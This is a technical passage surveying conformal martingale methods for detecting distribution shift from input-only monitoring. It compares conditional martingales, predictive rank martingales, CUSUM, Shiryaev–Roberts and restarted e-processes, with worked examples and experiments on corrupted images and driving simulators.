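The conditional conformal martingale of Shaer and colleagues keeps the set fixed and subtracts a charge from every bet. It works with u, the share of reference scores at or below the new one. A strange observation has a u near 1, but the player can bet in either direction, so the reversed convention makes no difference. Her capital is multiplied by

f(u) = 1 + κ · [ η(u − 1/2) − |η| · w ]

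where η is the direction and size of her bet, w is the charge, and κ = 1/(1/2 + w) rescales the bet so that she cannot go into debt.

The right charge depends on how badly the reference set can mislead. If we knew the true distribution function F of the scores before the change, F(x) would average exactly 1/2 over new scores x. The reference set provides only an estimate of F, and u is that estimate at x, so the average of u can miss 1/2 by at most the largest gap between the estimate and F. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, this gap is no larger than

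w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, w is about 0.039. If the gap is within this limit, the charge is at least as large as any average gain from sampling error, so the capital cannot grow on average while nothing changes. Ville's inequality then limits false alarms as before.

The charge also reduces the gain from a real change. If the scores rise by one standard deviation, the average of u rises to 0.76, which is 0.26 above 1/2. A charge of 0.039 removes 15% of that gain. If the scores rise by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the average rises by 0.056, and the same charge removes more than two thirds of the gain. With 100 reference scores the charge would be 0.122, and no bet on the smaller change could profit on average. The player would need about 475 reference scores before she could expect any gain. After tests on corrupted photographs,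 Shaer and colleagues consider about 500 reasonable.

If the average of u differs from 1/2 by more than the charge, the test is certain to raise an alarm eventually. Shaer and colleagues prove this for a change at the start of monitoring, and show that the expected delay is at most of order

(1/Δ²) · ln( 1/(αΔ) )

where Δ is what remains of the difference after the charge. Halving Δ makes this bound a little more than four times as large. They believe this to be the first guarantee of its kind for a conformal martingale.

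Liu and colleagues describe the same bet as an investment. The player keeps a share 1 − |η| of her capital in cash and puts the rest into one of two assets. One pays when u is high, the other pays when u is low, and the charge applies to both. This formulation removes several settings from the algorithm that adjusts η, including one that smooths the kink in |η| at zero. It also allows the restarts that protect against capital lost before a late change.

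### Using the exact law of the next rank

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, also keep the reference set fixed, but they calculate the dependence between ranks exactly. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Let Nⱼ be the number of earlier observations in the stream that fell into gap j. If nothing has changed, the t-th observation falls into gap j with probability

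(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t)

This is because the n reference scores and the t − 1 earlier stream scores divide the line into n + t intervals. Under exchangeability, the next score is equally likely to fall into any of these. Gap j contains Nⱼ earlier stream scores, so it consists of 1 + Nⱼ intervals.

Four reference scores create five gaps, and the first patient's score falls into each with probability 1/5. If it falls into the top gap, the next patient's score falls into that gap with probability 2/6 and into each of the other four with probability 1/6. Statisticians call this scheme a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball of each colour, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour.

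The player now chooses her own probabilities for the gaps. Her capital is then multiplied by the ratio of her probability for the gap that occurs to that gap's probability under the law. Kuang and Xia call the result a predictive rank martingale. The next table shows a player who puts all her probability on the top gap while successive patients fall into it.

| Patient | Probability of the top gap | Capital if the player wrongly assumes 1/5 each time | Capital under the exact law |
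|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 125 | 35 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 625 | 70 |
| 5 | 5/9 | 3,125 | 126 |

The naive player's capital passes 100 at the third patient, and the correct player's at the fifth. If nothing has changed, the probability that five patients in a row fall in the top gap is 1/126, so a fair bet on this run should return 126 times the stake.

In practice, Kuang and Xia use more cautious bets. Their main version, Order PRM, gives each observation a position from 0 (below every reference score) to 1 (above every reference score) and bets on the difference between this position and its predicted average. In the example above, the difference is 0.5 for the first patient, 0.42 for the second and 0.36 for the third. Another version is designed for symmetric changes, which both Order PRM and the conditional martingale miss.

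In general, if the change came at the start of monitoring, the average difference at step t is proportional to (n + 1)/(n + t), almost the same factor as in a growing set. So a fixed reference set does not eliminate dilution in this method, because each high score raises the predicted probability of another, just as it would if the top gap had been wide all along. The conditional martingale avoids this because its penalty stays the same however long the stream runs, but its guarantee is different.

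### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

The guarantee of Shaer and colleagues applies to the hospital's particular reference set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The guarantee does not limit this chance for the remaining sets. Liu and colleagues give the overall bound as α + (1 − α)δ, which is 14.5% for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the values Shaer and colleagues use in their synthetic experiments.

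The actual rate can be far below the bound. Kuang and Xia simulated 10,000 streams of 20,000 normal scores for each of several sizes of reference set, and no method exceeded 5%. But a hospital that wants a guarantee of 5% overall needs a stricter test. For example, it could choose δ = 0.01 and run the test at a level of 4%. With 1,000 reference scores, this would increase the charge from 0.039 to 0.051 and the alarm threshold from 20 to about 25.

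The predictive rank martingale limits the chance of a false alarm to α on average over all possible reference sets, with no added δ. A hospital with an unrepresentative set may still face a much higher chance than α. A company that monitors hundreds of hospitals, each with its own reference set, would probably care about the average. A single hospital might prefer a guarantee for the set it has, even one that fails with a known small probability.

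Kuang and Xia prove that a test would be useless if it met the stronger requirement of limiting the chance of a false alarm to α for every reference set. The test's chance of detecting any change would also be at most α. This is because any reference set could have come from a distribution that almost always produces scores like the new ones and only rarely produces scores like those in the set. In that case nothing has changed, so the test must raise an alarm on the new scores with probability at most α.

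The conditional martingale also requires scores without ties. Kuang and Xia ran it on fair coin tosses coded as 0 and 1, with 1,000 reference tosses and no change. A 1 always has u = 1 and a 0 has u of about 0.5, so the average u is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The martingale raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. Order PRM, which breaks ties at random, did so in 3.4%. An engineer whose risk scores are whole numbers should break ties before using the martingale. With continuous scores, Kuang and Xia prove that its false-alarm rate is at least 1.2% at a nominal 1%, but only for five reference scores and δ = 0.9, a setting nobody would choose in practice.

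### How the methods compare on simulated data

Kuang and Xia reran the synthetic tests of Shaer and colleagues, in which the score is normally distributed, the reference set has 1,000 members and α is 0.05. The table shows how many observations after the change it took for 80% of 1,000 runs to raise an alarm. For delayed changes, it excludes runs that raised an alarm before the change.

| Change in the mean, in standard deviations | Growing set | Conditional | Order PRM |
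|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at once | 37 | 30 | 24 |
| 1.5, at once | 24 | 17 | 15 |
| 2, at once | 19 | 13 | 11 |
| 2, at observation 200 | 38 | 34 | 27 |
| 2, at observation 600 | 61 | 55 | 43 |
| 2, at observation 4,000 | 167 | 147 | 113 |
| drift of 0.015 per observation | 76 | 77 | 68 |
| drift of 0.03 per observation | 52 | 49 | 44 |
| drift of 0.05 per observation | 40 | 37 | 33 |

Order PRM is fastest in every row and needs 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale. The growing set is slowest in every row except the one with the slowest drift, where it is as fast as the conditional martingale.

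Dilution explains little of this. In the first row, 37 new observations among more than 1,000 reduce the difference by less than 4%. The limits on the bets probably matter more. In the code that Kuang and Xia describe, one observation can multiply the capital by at most 1.25 with the growing set, about 1.43 with the conditional martingale and 1.5 with Order PRM. The three methods therefore need at least 14, 9 and 8 observations, respectively, to reach the threshold of 20, however extreme the observations are. A growing set with larger bets might do nearly as well on these large changes. A fairer test of dilution would give all methods the same limits and use a small change and a small reference set.

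### A ceiling on power

If the hospital has too few observations from before the change, some changes will remain uncertain however long it watches. An endless stream can reveal the new distribution exactly, but it adds nothing to what the hospital knows about the old one. If the reference scores had also come from the new distribution, the stream would look the same, but nothing would have changed, and the test could raise an alarm with probability at most α. Only the reference scores differ between the two cases, so they limit how well the test can tell the cases apart.

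For a normal score whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia show that the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most

Φ( √n · |μ| − z )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The bound covers every test that limits false alarms to α on average for all distributions. It therefore applies to a growing set too, with n counting all the scores from before the change.

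For a move of a fifth of a standard deviation, the ceiling is 23% with 20 scores, 64% with 100 and 99.8% with 500. This is consistent with Shaer and colleagues' proof that detection is certain, because the proof requires a reference set for which the difference exceeds the charge, and a small set may not provide one. Kuang and Xia prove that the detection probability of their own test approaches 1 as the reference set grows, provided that the change affects the average the test bets on. A hospital worried about small changes should therefore keep a larger archive of old records, because monitoring for longer cannot make up for a small archive.

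## How long does the test take to raise an alarm?

A large archive makes a change detectable, but the hospital also wants the alarm to come soon. The detection delay, counted here in patients, is longer under a stricter false-alarm guarantee, because the test needs more evidence before it can raise an alarm. The delay also depends on how the player managed her capital before the change.

### Two promises about false alarms

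The guarantee described so far limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Engineers often prefer to set a minimum average run length, which is the mean number of observations before the first false alarm when nothing changes. A hospital might accept an average of one false alarm per 10,000 patients.

No test can limit the probability of a false alarm to less than 100% and also have a finite average run length. If the limit is 1% and no change occurs, the test has at least a 99% chance of running forever without an alarm, so its average run length is infinite.

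Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider the first promise appropriate when a false alarm would have unacceptable consequences, and the second when occasional false alarms are tolerable. They also point out that a test can keep the second promise and still have a high chance of an early false alarm. For example, a test that raised an alarm at the first patient with probability 1/2, and otherwise waited for 20,000 patients, would have an average run length of about 10,000. They therefore also require that, if the promised average is c, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/c. Their own method meets this requirement.

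### How a quiet period uses up capital

The bet 2 − 2p typically lost capital while nothing changed, and so does every fixed bet f(p) except f(p) = 1, which leaves capital unchanged. While nothing changes, the p-values are uniform, and the average of log f(p) is less than the logarithm of the average of f(p), which is log 1 = 0. The capital therefore tends to zero.

Vovk and colleagues measured the loss for a Simple Jumper with three accounts. After a million p-values simulated from a stream with no change, the median capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, so it had fallen by a factor of ten about every 580 observations. Shortly before the 200,000th observation, the capital became too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

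After a change, the player must win all of this back before she can make any progress towards the threshold. Suppose she loses ℓ per observation from the logarithm of her capital before the change and gains g afterwards. If the change comes after T observations, the delay is roughly

( ℓT + log(1/α) ) / g

If the mean of a normal score moves from 0 to 1.2 and a player knows the ideal bet for this change, ℓ and g are both 0.72. After 10,000 quiet patients, she needs about 10,000 patients after the change to raise an alarm, even if we ignore the dilution from a growing reference set.

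Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can grow at least in proportion to T. In their example, the scores are uniform on [0,1] before the change and have a density proportional to eˣ after it, and the player again uses the ideal bet. She loses 0.041 per observation before the change and can gain at most 0.459 from each one after it, so she needs at least 0.09T observations to recover, or about 900 when T = 10,000.

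The true delay is much longer than this bound, which assumes the largest possible gain at every observation. Just after the change the average gain is only about 0.041, and dilution reduces it to zero after roughly another T observations. By then she has typically regained little more than a third of her loss in log capital, and her capital starts to fall again. If T is large, she will probably never raise the alarm.

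A player does better by spreading her capital over a rich enough collection of bets, including very small ones. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a delay growing slightly faster than √(T log T) is enough for such mixtures, though this is still a long wait after a long quiet period.

### Betting only when there is something to bet on

An obvious remedy is to stop the capital from falling below some small value, but this gives the player free money and breaks the guarantee. Eliades and Papadopoulos (2021), in *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, report that they had tried it themselves and lost validity. Their replacement, cautious betting, uses two players. The first bets at every step, and her capital is M. The second watches her and bets

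hₙ(p) = fₙ(p) if Mₙ₋₁ / min(Mₙ₋₁, …, Mₙ₋W) > ε, and hₙ(p) = 1 otherwise

where W is the length of a window and ε is a threshold. The second player therefore keeps her money until the first has recently made a large enough profit from a low point. Only the second player's capital can raise the alarm. The guarantee holds because the decision to bet depends only on earlier p-values, and both possible bets integrate to 1.

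Because she is cautious, she misses the gains that she waits for before betting. With the bet 2 − 2p and ε = 10, she would sit out the first four p-values of 0.05 and need eight more to reach 100 from a capital of 1. With a fixed bet, chance streaks will also lead her to bet now and then during a quiet period. She usually loses then, so her capital still declines, though more slowly than the first player's.

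### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Two older rules from quality control avoid the debt by considering every possible starting time. If M is a conformal martingale that never reaches zero, the ratio Mₙ/Mᵢ is what a player would have now if she had started with 1 just after observation i. The CUSUM rule raises an alarm when the best of these ratios reaches a threshold c:

Cₙ = max { Mₙ/Mᵢ : i = 0, …, n − 1 } ≥ c

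The Shiryaev–Roberts rule uses their sum:

Rₙ = Mₙ/M₀ + Mₙ/M₁ + … + Mₙ/Mₙ₋₁ ≥ c

Neither rule requires a record of past capital, because each statistic follows from its previous value and the latest bet:

Cₙ = fₙ(pₙ) · max(Cₙ₋₁, 1)  and  Rₙ = fₙ(pₙ) · (Rₙ₋₁ + 1)

with C₀ = R₀ = 0. These formulas also avoid the problem of numbers too small for the computer.

For both rules the average run length is at least c. The sum is the total capital of players who each start with 1, with a new player joining before every observation. The game is fair, so on average the total equals the number of players who have joined. At the alarm the total is at least c, so on average at least c players have joined. CUSUM uses the maximum, which never exceeds the sum, so it never raises an alarm earlier than the sum does.

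With the bet 2 − 2p and c = 10,000, fifteen p-values of 0.05 in a row always trigger the CUSUM alarm, however long the stream ran before the change. The ordinary martingale with a threshold of 100 needs eight such p-values at the start of the stream, but about 485 if a thousand observations came before the change.

A false alarm can come much earlier or later than the average run length. Vovk and colleagues ran the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with c = 1,000,000 on 100,000 simulated streams without a change. The mean run length was 1.125 million observations, and the standard deviation was almost the same. A quarter of the runs ended before 320,000 observations. They remark that this variability may be a problem if retraining a model takes planning.

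For users who prefer a fixed schedule, they used simulation to choose CUSUM thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm within a million observations to at most 1%. This works for any data because the p-values are uniform whatever the distribution. A constant threshold of 400,000 is enough, as is a threshold of 4n at the nth observation, which is lower for the first 100,000 observations. With the Simple Jumper, they estimate that the ordinary martingale with a threshold of 100 is better only for roughly the first 900 observations.

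Their experiment on wine data fits this estimate. The stream switched from white to red after 1,000 wines. The score used no labels, only the distance from a wine's measurements to the nearest training example. The median delay was 29 observations with the ordinary martingale at a threshold of 100, 29 with CUSUM at 10,000 and 27 with Shiryaev–Roberts at 1,000,000. Over a thousand observations without a change, the Jumper's value falls by a factor of about 50, so the ordinary martingale then has to grow by a factor of about 5,000 to reach its threshold, which is not much easier than the factor of 10,000 CUSUM needs.

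CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can still be slow if the martingale they use is poorly placed to profit from the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give two examples in which the delay is at least of order √c when the change comes after √c observations. In one, the bet earns nothing on average from the change. In the other, the player starts with her capital divided equally between two bets, one of them ideal for the coming change. The ideal bet is bolder, so it loses more before the change. For c = 1,000,000, the change comes after 1,000 observations, when the ideal bet typically holds only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of her capital. Both rules compare the martingale only with its own past values, so they do nothing to restore the ideal bet's share. The Simple Jumper avoids the problem because its common pot keeps some money in every account.

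### Restarting the bets with weights

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas remove the inherited division by starting a completely new player before each observation. Player k divides her capital among the available bets as if nothing had happened before, and by time t it has grown or shrunk to Mₖ,ₜ. The test then adds up the players' capital with weights:

Sₜ = w₁M₁,ₜ + w₂M₂,ₜ + … + wₜMₜ,ₜ

If the weights add up to at most 1 and the alarm threshold is 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The weights divide a budget of 1 among bets, one for each starting time, and the money reserved for a bet is not at risk until that bet starts. The total of the money in play and the money in reserve is a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas call this total a conformal e-process. If every weight is 1 instead, the same sum takes at least c observations on average to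 reach a threshold c when there is no change. With a single fixed bet, this sum is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

For one fixed bet, the weighted sum is as easy to update as the older rules:

Sₜ = f(pₜ) · (Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

After a change at time T, the player who starts at T + 1 matters most. She has lost nothing during the quiet period, but her envelope contains only wₜ₊₁ with t = T, and it must grow to 1/α. Her best possible growth per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution P₁ from the old distribution P₀,

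KL = average over P₁ of log( p₁(x) / p₀(x) )

where p₀ and p₁ are the two densities. It measures how strongly a typical new observation favours P₁ over P₀. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas choose weights that shrink only slightly faster than 1/k, so the envelope costs little more than log T. The leading term of the delay is then

log T / KL

For a normal score whose mean moves from 0 to 1.2, KL = 1.2²/2 = 0.72. With T = 10,000, the leading term is 9.21/0.72, or about 13 observations.

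This rate is asymptotic. It describes a sequence of streams in which the change comes later and later, and it doesn't guarantee the delay in any one stream. The leading term omits the evidence needed to reach the threshold, log(1/α), and the amount by which the paper's weights are smaller than 1/T, both of which matter in practice. The next table includes both for α = 5%, using the paper's recommended weights. It assumes the ideal bet and ignores dilution and random variation.

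| Observations before the change | Ordinary martingale | Restarted, leading term | Restarted, with both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,004 | 10 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 10,004 | 13 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,004 | 19 | 31 |

No test with the same limit on false alarms can improve on the leading term uniformly over a range of late change times, even when both distributions are known. This is because the limit α has to cover about T possible change times, so the evidence for any one of them must be about T times stronger. If the test must instead meet a minimum average run length of c, the corresponding delay is log c / KL, which does not grow with T.

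Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also simulated the restarted method for this change, with α = 5%, 50 streams for each change time T and a power bet with ε = 0.15. They followed each stream for 5T observations after the change. At T = 2,000, the restarted method detected the change in every stream, with a median delay of 34.5. At T = 250, it detected the change in only 28% of streams, probably because dilution soon eliminates the very small p-values that a power bet gains from. The ordinary martingale did not detect the change in any stream at either change time.

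The comparison exaggerates the advantage of restarting, because this power bet loses capital exceptionally fast. After 2,000 observations without a change, it typically leaves about 10⁻⁹⁰⁹ of the starting capital, while the Simple Jumper would still leave more than 10⁻⁴. A fairer comparison would use a milder bet for the ordinary martingale.

### What a score costs in delay

All these delays depend on the KL divergence between the distributions of the score, which may be smaller than the divergence between the inputs. By the data-processing inequality, reducing an input x to a score s(x) can never increase the divergence:

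KL(scores) ≤ KL(inputs)

The two divergences are equal only if the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) can be computed from the score. The leading term of the delay is inversely proportional to the divergence, so a score that keeps half the divergence doubles that term.

Suppose a record contains two independent, normally distributed blood measurements, and the mean of each moves by 1.2 standard deviations. The divergence between records before and after the change is 1.44. A score that uses one measurement keeps 0.72, so after 10,000 patients the leading term is 13 observations instead of 6. A score that uses their sum keeps the full 1.44, because the likelihood ratio depends only on the sum. But the right score depends on the change, which nobody knows in advance.

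Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore let the test learn a better order for the scores as it runs. The test divides the stream into short blocks and draws a histogram of the p-values in the latest complete block. In the next block, it rearranges the p-values so that those falling where the histogram was most crowded become the largest. If a measurement has become more variable, for example, p-values near 0 and near 1 are both common, and the rearrangement makes both groups large. The player then needs to bet only on large p-values, which she does with a long fixed list of increasing functions.

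The guarantee still holds because the rearrangement depends only on earlier p-values. A score learned from the raw observations without restriction could break the guarantee. For instance, a score of 0 for every value already seen and 1 for any new value would make the newest observation look unusual every time, even without a change.

Learning a new order cannot restore information that the original score discarded. The sum of the two measurements keeps the full divergence for one particular change. The proof of optimality keeps it for any change by using an original score that gives every possible input a different number. Such a score exists in theory, but for images or long records it would scatter similar inputs over the whole range, so the histogram would need an enormous amount of data before it showed a pattern.

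The published learning schedule is also far too slow for practical use. The number of histogram bins grows so slowly that the second bin appears only after about 10¹¹¹ observations. Until then, with only one bin, the rearrangement changes nothing and the player is betting that p-values will be large. The schedule is used to prove the theorem, while the simulations use fixed scores. An engineer could choose, for example, blocks of 200 observations and ten bins without losing the false-alarm guarantee, but the proof of the optimal delay would no longer apply.

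## What have experiments with input-only tests found?

Most of the delays given so far come from formulas or simulated scores. Fewer experiments use real images or driving simulators, where a trained network produces the score and the score's distribution has no known formula.

### Early experiments, 2017 to 2020

Volkhonskiy and colleagues measured how much longer a martingale takes to detect a change because it assumes nothing about the data's distribution. They simulated streams of single normal measurements with variance 1, whose mean moved from 0 to 1, 1.5 or 2 after 100 or 200 observations. They calculated the scores from 200 separate training observations and let the reference set grow with the stream. They reset the capital to 1 whenever it fell below 1, as in the CUSUM rule, so Ville's inequality no longer applied. They therefore used simulation to relate the detection delay to the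 share of streams with an alarm before the change.

For comparison, they ran two kinds of CUSUM detector. One used the exact distributions before and after the change. The other assumed only that both were normal with variance 1, and treated the two means as unknown. The table gives the average delay when the change came after 100 observations and 5% of streams raised a false alarm before it.

| Detector | Mean moves to 1 | Mean moves to 1.5 | Mean moves to 2 |
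|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, exact distributions | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Martingale, likelihood ratio | 14.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Martingale, nearest neighbours | 33.5 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| CUSUM, unknown means | 61.6 | 19.5 | 10.1 |

The martingales took two to six times as long to detect a change as the detector with exact distributions, but they were faster than the CUSUM detector with unknown means. The second comparison is a little unfair because the likelihood-ratio score assumed a new mean near 1, while the CUSUM detector assumed that both means were near 0. The gap narrowed when the change came later. When the smallest change came after 200 observations, the delay was 38 with this CUSUM detector and 31 with nearest neighbours.

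The choice of bet mattered about as much as knowledge of the distributions. The martingales in the table used a bet that multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. With an average of all the power bets, the nearest-neighbour delay for the smallest change rose from 34 observations to 193. That average increases the capital only when the p-value is below about 0.17, and a shift of one standard deviation produces too few p-values that small for quick detection.

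Vovk's 2020 note on concept shift uses the USPS digits, which contain a change that nobody introduced deliberately. The stream consists of the original training set of 7,291 images followed by the original test set of 2,007. One of his scores depends only on the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour, regardless of their labels. The note's main test still needs labels, because it ranks each image only among the earlier images of the same digit. An engineer without labels would have to rank each image among all the earlier ones instead.

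Vovk plots the capital of this test but doesn't give its final value. He says it ends slightly lower than when the score uses the nearest image of the same digit. The large capital in his review and an even larger one of 5.16 × 10⁴³ in the note both come from scores that use the labels, so neither is evidence about input-only tests. He also admits to some data snooping, since he chose the bet's settings partly because they worked on this dataset. With the score from his review, the capital of the test that ranks within each digit began to climb only in the last 2,007 images, which suggests that digits in the test set look different from those in the training set.

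Cai and Koutsoukos tried their autoencoder and one-class scores on a simulated automatic emergency brake and on a network that controls a car directly from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In CARLA, the martingale could detect attacks that someone could stage on a real road without access to the car's software. Scoring an image took about as long as running the driving network, which is fast enough for real time.

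*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* returns to the emergency brake, where a network estimates the distance to an obstacle. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered to make the network's estimate wrong. The score uses the network's estimate as well as the image, but it still needs no label because the network computes the estimate from the image. In simulations, the test detected the altered images with a short delay.

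These simulations show that the scores can react quickly to camera images. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because consecutive frames of a drive are not exchangeable. Ville's inequality therefore doesn't limit the false-alarm rate, which has to be estimated by counting alarms on ordinary drives.

### Corrupted photographs

The 2026 experiments use ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, copies of two standard image collections with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. In both experiments, the reference images are clean, the images in the stream are damaged from the first one on, and the score is the entropy of a classifier's prediction.

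Shaer and colleagues used ImageNet-C at the highest severity and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They compared their conditional martingale with one whose reference set grows, starting both with 100, 500 or 4,000 clean images. The conditional martingale detected the change faster overall when it started with 500 or more images, but not with 100. Out of 150 runs starting with 100 images, 9 with the conditional martingale and 4 with the growing set reached the end of the stream, after 37,500 images, without an alarm.

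All of those failures involved "digital" damage, which includes pixelation and heavy compression. This group also had the longest delays, while blur and simulated weather changed the entropy more. Damage counts as subtle here if it hardly changes the entropy, however bad the picture looks to a person. A different score might therefore rank the 15 corruptions differently.

Kuang and Xia ran a similar test on CIFAR-10-C with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, but allowed only 20, 30 or 50 clean reference images. For each number of reference images, they combined the 15 corruptions at the highest severity with 10 random selections of images, which gave 150 runs of up to 5,000 images. They tested Order PRM and a portfolio that puts half the starting capital into Order PRM and half into a version that bets on how far a score lies from the middle of the reference scores. The table shows how many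 images each method needed before 80% of the runs had raised an alarm at a threshold of 20.

| Clean reference images | Order PRM | Portfolio | Growing set | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

The correction for sampling error explains the last column. With Kuang and Xia's setting of δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.30 for 20 reference images, 0.25 for 30 and 0.19 for 50. The average rank that the player bets on can differ from 1/2 by at most 0.5, so with 20 images the correction removes more than half of even the largest possible gain. Even with this correction, the conditional martingale had a looser guarantee than Order PRM, with an overall bound on false alarms of 9.75% rather than 5%.

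All three sizes are far below the roughly 500 that Shaer and colleagues recommend. The table is useful to someone with very few clean examples, but the difference is smaller than it shows for anyone with an archive of normal size. Order PRM's lead over the conditional martingale was much smaller in the simulations with 1,000 reference scores.

The 80% figure also combines all the corruptions. Each kind of damage accounts for 10 of the 150 runs, so a method could miss three kinds completely and still reach 80%. Since digital damage took so long to detect on ImageNet-C, a delay of 20 images may be a poor guide to the hardest cases.

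On these images the portfolio needed 5 to 12 more observations than Order PRM to detect the change, but it can also detect changes in which high and low scores balance. Kuang and Xia simulated three such changes with 1,000 reference scores. In one, the standard deviation rose by half. In the other two, the distribution's shape changed while its mean and variance stayed the same. Within 1,000 observations the portfolio detected nearly every change, while Order PRM, the conditional martingale and the growing set detected almost none. A hospital that doesn't know which way its scores will move should probably accept the small extra delay.

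Both groups measured false alarms on simulated independent scores. This is reasonable for shuffled photographs, where the theorems apply, but much less informative about the stream from a camera or a bedside monitor.

### False alarms from correlated inputs

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, and consecutive sensor readings are usually close in value. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this dependence violates exchangeability. A martingale can then raise an alarm even when the camera, road and weather have not changed.

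Suppose a camera records ten almost identical frames of each scene, and the scenes themselves are independent. If the reference set is large, all ten frames get about the same p-value. With the bet 2 − 2p, one scene multiplies the capital by

(2 − 2p)¹⁰

This factor is at least 100 whenever p is below about 0.21. The first scene alone therefore has about a 21% chance of raising a false alarm, when the chance for the whole stream should be at most 1%. The factor averages 2¹⁰/11, or about 93, per scene, but in a fair game it would average 1.

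A simulation by Shaer and colleagues shows the effect, although they designed it to compare the speed of three tests. Each value in the stream was 0.7 times the previous one plus independent normal noise with variance 1, so the mean and spread stayed constant. The conditional martingale still raised alarms, and sooner than the other two tests, which were the martingale with a growing set and a test that bets on pairs of observations.

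In that comparison an alarm counted as a success, because the hypothesis was that the values are independent draws from the reference distribution. An engineer monitoring a sensor with the same behaviour would consider it a false alarm. The stream's values were also more spread out than standard normal ones, but a linear bet cannot profit from a symmetric difference in spread, so the gain must have come from the correlation. A high value is usually followed by another high value, so a player who adapts to recent ranks can guess whether the next one will be high or low.

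The simplest remedy is to test fewer observations. In the camera example, testing one frame per scene makes the p-values independent again. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.7, readings ten steps apart have a correlation of only 0.03, which still affects the test, but far less. The drawback is that the player then bets only once every ten readings.

A second option is to score only the part of each reading that the previous one does not predict. In the simulated stream, subtracting 0.7 times the previous value leaves independent noise, and a martingale on that noise is valid. But a lasting rise of 1 in the readings then raises the noise by only 0.3, so a real change takes longer to detect. With real sensors, the engineer also has to estimate how each reading depends on earlier ones, and any dependence her model misses can still cause false alarms.

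Shuffling is a good control for other purposes, but it does not reveal this problem because it destroys the correlation along with any shift. The capital stays low on the shuffled copy in either case. A more useful control is to run the test on old data, in their original order, from several periods that the staff consider stable. If alarms are common there, the inputs are too strongly correlated for the guarantee to be of much use.

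### From planted changes to real drift

The delays of 20 to 40 images in the table above depend on conditions that a deployed model rarely meets. For example, the damage starts with the first image, before the player has had time to lose any capital. In Kuang and Xia's simulations, a quiet period of 4,000 observations made Order PRM's delay about ten times as long.

Another assumption is that the damage affects every image. Suppose instead that only one of a hospital's ten scanners has a fault, which moves the entropy by one standard deviation in one image out of ten. The average share of clean reference scores below a new one then rises from 0.5 to 0.526, instead of 0.76. With 500 reference images and δ = 0.05, the conditional martingale's charge is 0.061, which exceeds this rise of 0.026, so the capital cannot grow on average. The hospital would need about 2,700 reference images for the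 capital to grow on average. With a growing reference set that starts from 500 images, even the best linear bet would typically take the capital no higher than 8, and the threshold is 20. Ten separate martingales, one for each scanner, would find this fault much sooner, although each would need a higher threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

Real drift may also be gradual, and the experiments on real data provide little evidence about that case. Vovk, Petej and colleagues built their wine stream from real measurements, but they joined the white and red wines at a single point, so the change is abrupt. The USPS digits contain a change that was not introduced artificially, but the published result is the growth of the capital rather than a detection delay.

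The experiments described here also cover a narrow range of data, and none monitors a stream of text or real medical records. Shaer and colleagues name medical monitoring and language models as possible uses, and suggest a language model's stated confidence as a score, but they tested their method on simulated numbers and photographs. Hennhöfer and colleagues use Shuttle, a standard dataset of numerical records for anomaly detection. In one demonstration, an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration records flagged 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alerts were false, against a target of at most 20%. The task was to find individual anomalous records, so these results don't measure how quickly a martingale would react to a lasting change.

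Detection delays are hard to measure on natural streams because nobody knows exactly when a natural drift began. For the same reason, it is often unclear whether an early alarm was false. A hospital could instead use events with known dates, such as the replacement of a blood analyser or the opening of a new ward. It would replay its old records in their original order, count the patients between each event and the next alarm, and count the alarms in months without such events.

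## Why can a test on inputs not see a change in how labels depend on them?

Any test that uses only inputs would miss a new strain that left the records unchanged, even an input-only martingale that reacted quickly to every dated event. A short proof shows why, without assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution.

### The proof

Suppose monitoring begins with an archive D of old observations, which may include their labels. The inputs X₁, X₂, … then arrive one at a time, and the computer has a supply of random numbers U for breaking ties. After each input, the monitoring rule decides whether to raise an alarm, and the decision can depend only on D, U and the inputs so far. Whether the rule ever raises an alarm is therefore a function

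A = g(D, U, X₁, X₂, …)

which equals 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose that P(Y given X) changes after monitoring begins, while the sequence of inputs keeps its distribution. The archive comes from before the change, and the random numbers have nothing to do with patients. Everything that g depends on therefore has the same joint distribution as it would without a change, and so does A:

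P(alarm after the concept shift) = P(alarm with no change) ≤ α

A rule that ignored the patients and raised an alarm at random with probability α would do at least as well.

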